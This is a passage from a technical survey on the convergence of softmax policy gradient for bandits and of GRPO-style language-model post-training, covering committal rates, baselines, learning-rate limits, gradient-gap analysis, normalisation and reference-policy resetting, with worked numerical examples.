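The sampled gradient equals the exact gradient on average, but its random part still has a cost, because expected reward is a curved function of the logits. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, set out the standard argument. For rewards between 0 and 1, one update changes expected reward $J$ on average by at least

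$$\eta\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2-\tfrac52\,\eta^2 .$$

The first term is the progress from moving along the gradient. The second bounds how much noise can reduce that progress, using limits on the curvature of $J$ (smoothness) and on the average squared length of the sampled gradient (bounded variance).

With a constant learning rate, this bound no longer guarantees progress once the squared gradient length falls below $2.5\,\eta$. The usual remedy is to shrink the learning rate during training or, if the number of updates is known in advance, to choose a small constant one. For $T$ updates, the best constant learning rate guarantees an average squared gradient length of at most $\sqrt{10/T}$. A guarantee of 0.01 requires 100,000 updates, compared with 500 when the gradients are exact.

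Even then, convergence to a stationary point does not ensure high reward. A softmax policy's gradient approaches zero as the policy comes to pick one action almost every time, whichever action that is. With $K$ actions there are $K$ such end points, and usually only one is optimal. Mei and colleagues call convergence to a stationary point "an extremely weak guarantee for bandits".

### Updates that commit too early

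With exact gradients, some algorithms converge much faster than plain policy gradient. Natural policy gradient adds $\eta\,r(a)$ to each action's logit, and normalised policy gradient divides the gradient by its length. For both, the gap to the best reward shrinks exponentially. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that both can fail permanently when the algorithm must sample its actions.

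The natural gradient needs the reward of every action, but sampling an action gives only that action's reward. The standard estimate uses $r(a)/\pi(a)$ for the sampled action and zero for the rest. This estimate is unbiased, but the policy can still converge to the worse action. Suppose actions A and B have rewards 1 and 0.8, both start at 50% probability, and $\eta=1$. If the first sample is B, its logit rises by 1.6 and its probability rises to 83%. Sampling B again raises it to 93%, and a third time to 97%. The chance of sampling A shrinks so quickly that, with probability about 36%, the policy never samples A and converges to B.

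Plain policy gradient avoids this because its update for B contains the factor $1-\pi(B)$, which shrinks as B becomes more likely. After $t$ consecutive samples of B, the probability of A is roughly $1/(1.6\,t)$. The sum of these probabilities over all $t$ is infinite, so the policy will eventually sample A.

Mei and colleagues turn this contrast into a general test. Their committal rate measures how fast an algorithm would concentrate on action $a$ if it sampled nothing else:

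$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{\alpha\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\big(1-\pi_t(a)\big)<\infty\Big\}.$$

An algorithm can be certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate $\kappa(a)$ is at most 1 for every worse action $a$. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, while the natural and normalised gradients have infinite rates. A low rate isn't sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero.

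The same analysis implies a trade-off between speed and reliability. Under a mild monotonicity condition, if an algorithm commits as fast to some worse action as to the best one, it can converge faster than $1/t$ only if it sometimes fails to find the best action. Mei and colleagues point out that independent runs can make up for such failures. If each run failed 40% of the time, ten runs would all fail only about once in 10,000 attempts, but they would take ten times the compute of a single run.

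They also use the trade-off to explain why PPO and related algorithms are sensitive to the random seed, although PPO is only loosely related to the natural gradient. Their proofs assume positive rewards without noise. If wrong responses earn exactly zero and there is no baseline, sampling a wrong response leaves the logits unchanged, so a tabular policy can't commit to it in this way. The risk for language models is therefore greatest with graded rewards, because sampling a mediocre response can make it more likely.

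### Baselines can change the outcome

A baseline reduces noise, but Chung and colleagues (2021) showed that it can also determine where training ends up. They found that with a suitable baseline, the natural gradient can converge to the best action even though the gradient's variance is unbounded. According to Mei and colleagues, who extend this work, it mainly covered bandits with two or three actions.

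In the example above, a baseline of 0.9 lies between the two rewards. Sampling B now gives $0.8-0.9=-0.1$, which makes B less probable, while sampling A makes A more probable. The policy can't settle on B, and it converges to A exponentially fast. With a baseline of 1.1, sampling either action makes that action less probable, so the policy never settles on either. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the average gradient, but it changes the update from each sample. Choosing 0.9 requires knowing roughly what the best action earns.

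The policy's own average reward is a more natural baseline. As the policy concentrates on B, its average reward approaches 0.8, so further samples of B have almost no effect. Mei and colleagues cite a proof that this baseline restores convergence for the natural gradient, though the proof assumes shrinking learning rates and exact knowledge of the average. GRPO's group mean is an estimate of that average.

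Plain policy gradient doesn't need a baseline to converge, and a baseline can slow learning. Mei and colleagues tested ten actions, with the best one starting at a probability of 2% or 3%. Using a running average of past rewards as the baseline did worse than using no baseline. The policy mostly picked a fairly good action at first, so the baseline was close to that action's reward, and the best action got little credit when it was sampled.

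### Convergence with a constant learning rate

The standard argument needs a shrinking learning rate because it treats the noise as constant. Mei and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that for softmax policies the noise dies down by itself. When one action has nearly all the probability, sampling it produces a tiny update, because of the factor $1-\pi(a)$. Sampling another action produces a large update, but this rarely happens. For rewards between −1 and 1, the average squared length of the sampled gradient $g$ therefore satisfies

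$$\mathbb E\lVert g\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{8K^{3/2}}{\Delta^2}\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between any two actions' average rewards. The curvature of $J$ also shrinks in proportion to the gradient. The damage from noise is then proportional to $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$, as the progress is, and a small enough constant learning rate keeps it below the progress. Their choice is $\eta=\Delta^2/(40K^{3/2})$.

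With this learning rate, expected reward rises on average at every update and settles at some value. If no two actions have the same average reward, the policy must converge to a single action. If that action were suboptimal, the logits of better actions would rise on average. The proof shows that random fluctuations can't drive those logits to minus infinity, and that the suboptimal action's logit stays bounded above. The suboptimal action therefore couldn't take all the probability, so the policy must converge to the best action.

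The proof also bounds the expected gap by $C/t$, but $C$ contains $1/\mathbb E[c^2]$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. As in the exact-gradient analysis, $c$ is unknown, and here it is also random. One example in the paper has a long plateau whose length is inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability.

The current version of the paper corrects a mistake in the argument for convergence to the best action. In *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry and colleagues (2025) also found a gap in the paper's argument that total regret grows like $\log n$ over $n$ rounds. Lattimore calls the issue small and expects a corrected proof to give some power of $\log n$ instead.

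*Small Steps No More* (Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on the learning rate. If rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same expected reward, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. At high learning rates, expected reward may not rise on average, so the proof instead uses how often the policy samples each action.

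The proof first shows that the policy can't sample only one action forever. Suppose that from some point on it samples only action $i$. By a standard result in probability theory, if the policy samples an action only finitely often, that action's probabilities over all rounds have a finite sum. Each change to $i$'s logit is proportional to the combined probability of the other actions, so the total change is also finite. All logits therefore stay bounded, and every action keeps at least some fixed positive probability. The policy would then sample every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. Further steps show that the best action is among those that the policy keeps sampling, and that its logit eventually outgrows all the others.

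The guaranteed result can take an extremely long time to appear. In the earlier two-action example, if plain policy gradient uses a learning rate of 100 and the first sample is B, the difference between the two logits becomes 80, which leaves A with a probability of about $2\times10^{-35}$. The theorem still holds because the policy will eventually sample A, but that would take longer than any real run.

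The paper's simulations show the same problem. With four actions, all ten runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million updates, one of the ten runs at a learning rate of 100 was still far from the optimum, as were three of the ten at 1,000. Most of the other runs at these two higher rates reached much smaller errors than the runs at 1 and 10. A higher learning rate therefore speeds up the final stage of convergence but sometimes delays the start of that stage.

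### How small the learning rate must be for low regret

A few stuck runs don't contradict convergence with probability 1, but they can dominate the average regret. The learning rates that guarantee low regret are therefore much smaller than those that guarantee eventual convergence.

Lattimore reports that Baudry and colleagues analyzed the case of two actions and found that regret grows logarithmically when the learning rate is below the gap between the two average rewards, but may not when it is above the gap. With more than two actions, the limit on the learning rate also depends on the number of actions, $K$. For any learning rate above $3\ln 3/(K-1)$, there is a problem on which regret over $n$ rounds eventually grows at least like $n^{2/3}$, even though the best action's average reward is at least 0.5 higher than any other's. With ten actions, this threshold is about 0.37.

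Lattimore's discrete-time theorem covers any number of actions and allows several of them to be equally good. Write $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest gaps between the best reward and a worse one. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy that starts uniform, the theorem says that

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\ln(nK)}\qquad\text{implies}\qquad \mathbb E[\text{regret}]=O\!\left(\frac{K\,\ln K\,\ln n}{\eta}\right).$$

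The proof bounds how far the logit of the best action, $a^*$, can rise. The logits always sum to zero, and with high probability none falls below $-\ln n$, ignoring constants, so the best action's logit can't exceed about $K\ln n$. In each round it rises on average by $\eta\,\pi(a^*)$ times that round's expected regret. If $\pi(a^*)$ stays above roughly $1/K$, total regret therefore can't exceed about $K^2\ln n/\eta$. Accounting for how $\pi(a^*)$ grows during training replaces one factor of $K$ with $\ln K$. The small learning rate ensures that, with high probability, the best action's logit never falls more than 1 below a worse action's.

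The quadratic dependence on $\Delta_{\min}$ seems to be a real limitation of the algorithm. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows this for a continuous-time version, which replaces the separate updates with a random process that has the same mean and variance. In the paper's example, one action is the best, a second is worse by a small gap $\Delta$, and all the others are worse by 1. As the bad actions lose probability, the top two gain it. Whichever of them gets ahead gains faster, because each logit's average change is proportional to that action's own probability. The true difference in reward gives the best action a head start proportional to $\Delta$, while sampling noise gives one of the two, at random, a head start proportional to $\sqrt\eta$. If $\eta$ is well above $\Delta^2$, the noise largely determines which action wins.

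When the policy settles on the second-best action, it loses about $\Delta$ per round for the rest of the horizon. Regret then grows in proportion to $n$ when the number of actions is at least a constant times $\ln(n/\Delta)$. Lattimore believes the continuous process approximates the algorithm well but hasn't proved it. His simulations of the discrete algorithm with $\Delta=0.002$ show the same behaviour, although the effect seems to disappear with only three actions.

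In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove logarithmic regret in both continuous and discrete time. For rewards between 0 and 1, they allow learning rates up to $\Delta_{\min}/(2K)$. Their bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Lattimore's example has enough actions to make this constant larger than the number of rounds, so their bound doesn't contradict his result. Jia and Ouyang describe his lower bound as logarithmic, but it is linear in $n$ over the horizon he considers.

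### A million rounds with ten actions

With ten actions, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and a million rounds, regret can't exceed one million, so any larger bound is uninformative. Here $\ln(nK)$ is about 16.1, and Lattimore's theorem limits the learning rate to about $5\times10^{-6}$. The regret bound is then about 62 million if the hidden constant is set to 1, and about 2.7 billion with the constants from the proof.

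| Result | Learning rate | Guarantee in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues (2023) | $8\times10^{-6}$, if all ten rewards differ by at least 0.1 | Expected gap at most $C/t$, where $C$ is at least 25 million |
| *Small Steps No More* (2024) | Any constant | The best action wins eventually if there are no ties |
| Lattimore (2026), discrete time | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Regret at most about $6\times10^{7}$, with the hidden constant set to 1 |
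| Jia and Ouyang (2026), discrete time | 0.005 | Regret at most about $7\times10^{14}$ |

Part of the problem is that Lattimore's learning rate is too low for a run of this length. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0.9 and the other eight earn nothing. If the policy follows the average update at that learning rate, the best action's probability rises only from 10% to about 16% over the million rounds, and regret is about 760,000. Even with the hidden constant set to 1, the regret bound drops below the trivial bound only after more than 100 million rounds.

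Higher learning rates can work much better than these guarantees suggest. Mei and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, far above what their theorem would normally allow, on ten-action problems with noisy rewards and a uniform initial policy. The gap to the best reward, averaged over ten runs of two million updates, shrank roughly like $1/t$.

None of these numbers applies directly to a language model, which has far too many possible responses for such bounds to be useful and starts from a policy that is far from uniform. The proofs so far also give every action its own logit, whereas a language model computes the probabilities of all its responses from the same weights.

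### Shared parameters

The simplest model of such sharing is a linear softmax policy. Each action $a$ has a fixed list of features $x_a$, and its logit is the weighted sum $x_a\cdot w$, where all actions share the weights $w$. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, the 2025 paper on eventual convergence at any constant learning rate, proves its guarantee for this policy under certain conditions on the features. Two small examples show why some conditions are necessary.

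In the simplest failure, the policy can't represent the best choice. Suppose three actions each have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and the middle action is best. Its logit is always the average of the other two, so its probability can never exceed one third.

If some setting of the weights ranks all the actions by reward, adding a small multiple of that setting to the current weights shifts probability towards better actions and raises expected reward. The gradient therefore can't be zero at any finite weights unless all actions earn the same reward. Training can still drift towards a deterministic policy that picks the wrong action, as in the following case.

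| Action | Reward | First feature | Second feature | Initial change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.074 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.068 |

A large positive weight on the second feature ranks the actions correctly and gives A almost all the probability. But if training starts with equal probabilities and follows the exact gradient, C's poor reward lowers the weight on the first feature, which affects A's logit even more than C's. The last column shows the change in each logit per unit of learning rate. A's falls faster than C's, and B's doesn't change. With small enough steps, this continues throughout training. A stays at least as rare as C, and its probability keeps falling relative to B's, so the policy converges to B. If each action had its own logit, the policy would converge to A under the exact gradient.

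A could be a correct long derivation, C an incorrect one, and B a short answer that earns partial credit. Penalising C makes all long derivations less likely, including A. Sharing features can also speed up learning, if A has little in common with C or shares its features with other good responses.

Linear models have fixed features, whereas a language model's internal features change as it trains. Nobody could check the theorem's conditions on the features of every possible response, either. The theorem shows that convergence with shared parameters is possible, but not that a given language model has suitable features.

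### Groups with no reward signal

With rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gets a reward gradient from a prompt only if its group contains both a right and a wrong response. Suppose that the policy's success rate is 0.01 and that it draws 16 independent responses. The probability that all 16 fail is

$$0.99^{16}\approx0.85 ,$$

and the probability that all 16 succeed is negligible. About 85% of the groups therefore give no reward gradient. If the prompt comes up ten times during training and its success rate doesn't change, there is a 20% chance that it never produces a reward signal at all.

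If the algorithm subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, these empty groups don't bias the gradient's direction. The average update is exactly 15/16 of the true gradient, because the occasional large updates make up for the many zeros. With GRPO's division, a single success among 16 responses gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. The update for that prompt depends heavily on one response, which may have reached the right answer by a sound method or by luck.

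The share of empty groups falls to about 53% with 64 responses per group and about 8% with 256. But the policy still needs 100 responses on average for each success, so for the same total number of responses, larger groups mainly concentrate the same number of successes in fewer prompts. While a prompt's groups are empty, updates from other prompts can still raise or lower its success rate through the shared weights, and its own rewards can't correct a decline until a success appears.

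## Proofs written for language-model post-training

The proofs so far concern algorithms that maximise expected reward, sometimes with a penalty or bonus added. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes that objective, so a proof that GRPO converges is hard to interpret without knowing what it maximises instead.

### The objective behind GRPO

On a prompt with 0-or-1 rewards and success rate $p$, the standard deviation of a group's rewards approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group grows. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that GRPO's average update, without clipping or division by response length, is then the ordinary gradient divided by that standard deviation. By the chain rule,

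$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big),$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This function rises from 0 to $\pi$ as the success rate rises from 0 to 1, so on a single prompt it has the same maximum as the success rate itself.

With several prompts, GRPO increases the average of this function across prompts, and the policy with the higher average can have a lower average success rate. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0% to 1% adds about 0.20 to the function, as does raising it from 50% to 60% or from 99% to 100%. Suppose that shared weights force a choice between succeeding 80% of the time on each of two prompts, and succeeding 99% of the time on one and 57% on the other. The first policy has the higher average success rate (80% against 78%), but the second has the higher arcsine average (2.33 against 2.21).

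Small groups weaken this effect. In the large-group limit, the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. With $G$ responses per group, the average factor can't exceed about $\sqrt{G-1}$ when $p$ is near zero, because most groups contain no success. At a success rate of 1%, the average factor is about 3.7 for groups of 16, compared with 10 in the limit. The average update still follows the gradient of some increasing function of $p$, but that function depends on the group size.

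Dividing by response length, as the original GRPO does, can leave no objective at all. If an update is the gradient of an objective, any series of changes that returns the policy to its starting point must have a total gain of zero, just as a walk that ends where it began has no net climb. Take a prompt with two correct responses, of 100 and 200 tokens, and a policy that can adjust all its probabilities separately. The length-normalised update values a shift of probability from the long correct response to the short one at

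$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\left(\frac1{100}-\frac1{200}\right)$$

per unit of probability. This is 0.01 at a success rate of 20% and 0.0025 at 80%. Now shift some probability from long to short at 20%, and raise the success rate to 80% by moving probability from wrong responses to the short correct one. Then undo the first shift, and finally undo the rise. The two changes in success rate cancel, but the first shift gained four times as much as its reversal lost. The policy is back where it started with a net gain, which is impossible for the gradient of any function.

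Clipping causes a separate problem, because it makes the update depend on the older policy that produced the batch. Suppose a token with positive advantage has a probability ratio of 1.1 relative to one older policy and 1.3 relative to another. With a clipping range of 0.2, the token contributes to the gradient in the first case but not in the second, even though the current weights are the same. Because the update depends on more than the current weights, it can't be the gradient of a fixed objective. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the problem arises only when developers reuse a batch or train on stale data.

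### Success on the log-odds scale

Suk and Duan analyse an arbitrary sequence of updates, so they don't need an objective. Update $k$ changes the weights by $\eta_k w_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the step size and the direction $w_k$ has length at most 1. They track the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at a success rate of 50% and grows without limit as the success rate approaches 100%.

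Let $g^+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's correct responses, and $g^-$ the average over its wrong ones. Suk and Duan call $g^+-g^-$ the gradient gap and show that

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(g^+-g^-).$$

The gradient gap is thus the gradient of the log-odds. It lacks the factor $p(1-p)$, which makes the ordinary gradient small for very good and very bad policies alike. The alignment $\mu_k=w_k\cdot(g^+-g^-)$ measures how far an update points along the gap. For step sizes up to $1/(2\sqrt L)$, the central inequality is

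$$\left|\log\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}-\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}-\mu_k\eta_k\right|\;\le\;H\eta_k^2,\qquad H=L+8S^2 .$$

Here $S$ is the greatest length that $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ can have for any response, and $L$ limits how quickly it changes with the weights.

The gain $\mu_k\eta_k$ is proportional to the step size, while the possible error grows with the square of the step size. If $\eta_k$ is at most $\mu_k/(2H)$, the error is at most half the gain, so update $k$ raises the log-odds by at least $\mu_k\eta_k/2$. Over the whole run, the log-odds rise by at least $M/2$, where the cumulative alignment $M$ is the sum of $\mu_k\eta_k$ over all updates.

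For example, raising the success rate from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the log-odds from $\ln 0.25\approx-1.39$ to $\ln 9\approx2.20$, a difference of $\ln 36\approx3.58$. A cumulative alignment of about 7.2 guarantees this improvement. The same inequality limits the increase in log-odds to $1.5M$, so any run that obeys the step-size rule needs a cumulative alignment of at least about 2.4 to achieve it.

Suk and Duan calculate the alignment for a prompt with one correct and one wrong response, each with its own logit. When the update points along the gap, the alignment is always $\sqrt2$. Here $H$ is 16.5 and the largest permitted step size is about 0.043. The bound then guarantees a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 within 119 updates, and direct calculation shows that it takes 60.

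The theorem takes the alignment as given, which is a problem for language models. Exact gradients never have negative alignment, but the theorem sets no positive lower bound on it. A direction computed from a few responses may have negative alignment, and the proof doesn't show that sampling makes it positive. The step-size rule sets the step to zero when the alignment is negative, but a developer can't follow that rule because it depends on $g^+$ and $g^-$, which are averages over all correct and all wrong responses.

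Under the rule, Suk and Duan also prove that the success rate approaches 1 exactly when $M$ grows without limit. Since the gradient gap is the gradient of the log-odds, $M$ roughly measures the rise in log-odds. To show that training succeeds, one must therefore still show that useful alignment keeps accumulating, which requires an account of rare successes, misleading batches and interference between prompts.

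### A collapse with positive alignment

If the alignment never falls below some positive $\mu$, a constant step size no larger than either $\mu/(2H)$ or $1/(2\sqrt L)$ makes the failure rate shrink exponentially. Suk and Duan construct a problem that meets the same alignment condition, but where step sizes between $60\mu/(L+S^2)$ and $1/(2\sqrt{L+S^2})$ make the success rate drop at every update and tend to zero.

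They call the threshold sharp, which is true of how it scales with $\mu$, $L$ and $S$ but not of its numerical constants. The step size at which the example collapses is between about 500 and 1,000 times the one that guarantees convergence, and the theorems don't cover the step sizes in between.

The example has one correct response, two wrong ones and two weights. Increasing the first weight raises the logit of one wrong response and lowers that of the other. Increasing the second weight raises the logit of the correct response. At the start, one wrong response is slightly more probable than the other. The update changes the first weight to make that response less probable, which would raise the success rate if the step were small. But the step is so large that the other wrong response becomes more probable by the same margin, and the next update overshoots in the opposite direction. These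 changes to the first weight cancel out, but every update also lowers the second weight a little, so the logit of the correct response keeps falling.

With $S=1$ and a step size of 0.4, the success rate falls from 33% to 1% in about 2,200 updates. By then the cumulative alignment is about 15.6, which would have guaranteed a success rate above 99.9% if the steps had been small enough. The convergence theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.001 for the alignment in this example.

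Suk and Duan overstate the example when they call it a failure "even with perfect update directions". The directions have positive alignment, but they lie about 87 degrees from the gradient gap and lower the correct response's logit every time. The example therefore shows that positive alignment isn't enough to prevent collapse, not that following the exact gradient causes it. This matters for noisy updates, because a direction estimated from a few responses in a model with billions of weights could also lie far from the true gradient.

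They suggest that language models might be vulnerable because wrong responses are varied. When an update affects wrong responses very unevenly, some gain probability even as the average one loses it, and with large steps those gains dominate. Correct responses tend to resemble each other more, so they produce less of this effect in the opposite direction.

### Response length and high success rates

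For a response of $T$ tokens, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum of $T$ terms, one per token. If all the terms pointed the same way, the sum would grow like $T$ and its square like $T^2$, and the permitted step size would shrink like $1/T^2$. Suk and Duan improve the step size to $1/T$ by using the fact that each term, given the preceding tokens, averages to zero over the policy's choice of the next token. The terms therefore partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and the typical square of their sum grows only like $T$.

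A second example of collapse, in which the only correct response is one token repeated many times, shows that the $1/T$ scaling can't be improved in general. For the same alignment, doubling the response length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens halves the safe step size. GRPO's division by length scales the steps in the same way, so it can stabilise training even though it leaves the algorithm without an objective. Removing it, as Dr. GRPO does, may make training less stable.

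The token-level limit on the step size is also roughly proportional to the failure rate, $1-p$, except very close to perfect success. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes its step size proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This shrinks more slowly than the limit as $p$ approaches 1. Relative to the limit, GRPO's steps are three times as large at a success rate of 90% as at 50%, and ten times as large at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may explain why some runs level off below 100%.

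Suk and Duan's theorems don't establish this explanation. They show that staying within a limit is sufficient for progress, which doesn't prove that progress stops when the limit is exceeded. Suk and Duan also acknowledge that the factor $1-p$ plays no part in their collapse example. The response-level limit, $\mu_k/(2H)$, doesn't contain the factor either. A small enough constant learning rate would keep GRPO within that limit at every success rate.

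The results extend to many prompts if we treat the prompt as the first part of the response. The guarantee then covers the average success rate, so the success rate on individual prompts can still fall. GRPO normalises each prompt separately, so its update is no longer exactly proportional to the gradient gap for the whole batch. Suk and Duan argue that the two remain comparable if developers filter out prompts with extreme success rates.

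### What the experiments test

Suk and Duan simulated a linear softmax policy with 100 actions, using the same weights for all prompts and describing each prompt by ten numbers. They trained it with exact gradients on one prompt at a time, chosen from those with intermediate success rates, and evaluated it on 500 others. The policy improved quickly on some of the 500 and never improved on others. It improved most on prompts whose gradient gaps aligned best with the training updates.

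They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Each of the three runs used a different collection of problems.

| Problems | Updates | Learning rate | Maximum response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 3,000 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 256 tokens |
| DAPO-17k, competition problems | 1,051 | $10^{-6}$ | 2,048 tokens |
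| DeepScaleR, competition problems | 733 | $10^{-6}$ | 2,048 tokens |

Every update used four prompts with four responses each. Suk and Duan estimated the average alignment from the GRPO gradient, summed it over training, and plotted the total against accuracy on held-out problems. On all three collections, accuracy rose with cumulative alignment roughly as the theory predicts.

This is weak evidence for the theory. Cumulative alignment adds up only positive contributions, so it can't fall, and accuracy usually rises during successful training. Two rising quantities will be correlated whatever the mechanism. An estimate from 16 responses also has a lot of sampling noise. A direct test of the threshold would vary the learning rate on the same problems until training collapsed, and check whether the critical value changes with response length, but the runs used a single configuration for each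 collection.

### Curvature as a reason to normalise

Ge and colleagues explain GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a way of choosing step sizes, since flatter parts of the objective allow longer steps. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$, as a function of the weights, is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. The success rate is therefore flat where the policy almost always or almost never solves the prompt.

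This bound alone would suggest dividing the gradient by $p(1-p)$, but the resulting step can be long enough to leave the flat region. GRPO divides by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead. Ge and colleagues show that within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ of the current weights, the curvature is at most proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With their learning rate, a GRPO step always stays within that distance, so dividing by the square root is safe.

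The convergence theorems for GRPO and REINFORCE bound the smallest squared gradient over $T$ updates. GRPO's bound equals REINFORCE's multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards, so it is smaller when that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. If every prompt's success rate stayed at 50%, GRPO's bound would be 25% larger than REINFORCE's. At 5%, it would be about 45% smaller. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that GRPO converges faster on any particular problem.

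The theorems require exact gradients on each sampled prompt, fixed features and a single correct response per prompt. They also require different prompts to have orthogonal features, so that an update on one prompt does not affect the others. Ge and colleagues measured nearly orthogonal gradients early in training, which gives the orthogonality assumption some support. But if the assumption held exactly, training could not improve the policy on new prompts.

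In this setting, an update on a prompt never lowers that prompt's success rate, even when the rate is close to 100%. This counts against Suk and Duan's explanation of stagnation, at least for a policy with these properties and a small enough learning rate. Ge and colleagues ran experiments on GSM8K and MATH, another set of mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, normalising per prompt beat both no normalisation and a single normalisation for the whole batch. At 7 billion parameters, the three were statistically indistinguishable. Ge and colleagues attribute this to less variation between prompts, because the predicted advantage depends on that variation.

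Their guarantee concerns only the gradient, as does Pang and Jin's 2025 analysis of GRPO, according to Suk and Duan. In Suk and Duan's collapse example, the gradient vanishes exponentially fast while the success rate tends to zero, so a test based on the gradient alone would count the run as a success.

### Mroueh's fixed point

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses where GRPO ends up when it includes a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy. He drops clipping and divides training into rounds. At the start of each round, the previous policy's success rate determines the advantages of correct and wrong responses. The new policy is then the exact maximiser of the average advantage minus the penalty. If the reference policy has success rate $p_{\text{ref}}$, the success rate after round $n$ satisfies

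$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\nu}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\nu$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so every round's success rate exceeds the reference policy's. Mroueh shows that under further conditions the success rates converge to a fixed point, a value that the next round leaves unchanged.

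Without the division by the standard deviation, the exponential would be $e^{1/\beta}$, which gives the 71% limit calculated earlier for a reference success rate of 25% and a penalty of 0.5. With the division and $\nu=10^{-5}$, the success rate reaches 97% after the first round and 99.998% after the second. Normalising the advantages has the same effect as reducing the penalty from $\beta$ to about $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which nearly disappears as the success rate approaches 100%. A developer who sets $\beta$ as if the rewards were unnormalised would let the policy move much further from the reference than intended.

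Correct responses all receive the same advantage, so their probabilities keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference policy. In an actual training run, shared weights and sampling noise can change those proportions.

Mroueh's recursion assumes that each round finds the best policy among all possible policies. It gives the end point of each round, but not the number of gradient steps or samples needed to reach it. Mroueh also shows that the success rate stays near the fixed point when each round is solved only approximately, provided the errors are small. The exponential lower bound of Huang and colleagues for a fixed reference raises the question of whether gradient steps can make these errors small.

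### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues address coverage collapse by regularly replacing the reference policy with the latest policy, as the developers of some large runs also do. They call the general method approximate policy mirror descent. Each round has two steps.

1. Set the reference to the current policy $\pi_t$. The target is the penalised optimum, proportional to $\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.
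2. Train the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, to approximate that target.

If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is also the optimum under a single penalty of strength $\beta/t$ towards the starting model. Resetting thus reaches the same policy as a very weak fixed penalty, but through intermediate targets that are each close to the previous one.

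In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the best response starts with a probability of 5%, and the plain gradient lowers it to about 1.1% before it recovers. With exact rounds and $\beta=1$, the probability rises to 6.9% after one round, 18% after ten and 97% after sixty. It never falls, because each round multiplies the best response's probability by a larger factor than any worse response's.

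Actual training only approximates each target, and the errors can build up. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives a tolerance that is small enough to prevent this. Let $\mathcal C$ be the starting model's response coverage and $T$ the number of rounds. If in every round the KL divergence from the target satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\text{target}_t\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C\,T^2\ln(eT)},$$

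then the final policy's expected reward is within $\beta\ln(2\mathcal C)/T$ of the maximum. The number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the coverage, so a starting model with ten times worse coverage needs only a few more rounds for each unit of $\beta/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error.

Suppose the coverage is 10, $\beta$ is 1 (which makes Huang and colleagues' regularisation parameter, $1/\beta$, also 1) and the target error is 0.05. The theorem then requires $\ln(20)/0.05$, or 60 rounds after rounding up. Each round must be accurate to a KL divergence of

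$$\frac{1}{64\times10\times60^2\times\ln(60e)}\approx8.5\times10^{-8}.$$

This allows an error of about 0.02 percentage points in each probability for a choice between two equally likely responses, and an average divergence of less than $10^{-10}$ per token for a 1,000-token response.

The tolerance must be this tight because the best responses may be rare. An error that is tiny on average could still remove most of their probability on some prompts, leaving later rounds little to amplify. Even within the tolerance, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover every prompt. With 60 rounds, it guarantees that the best responses always keep at least half their initial probability on at least 78% of prompts.

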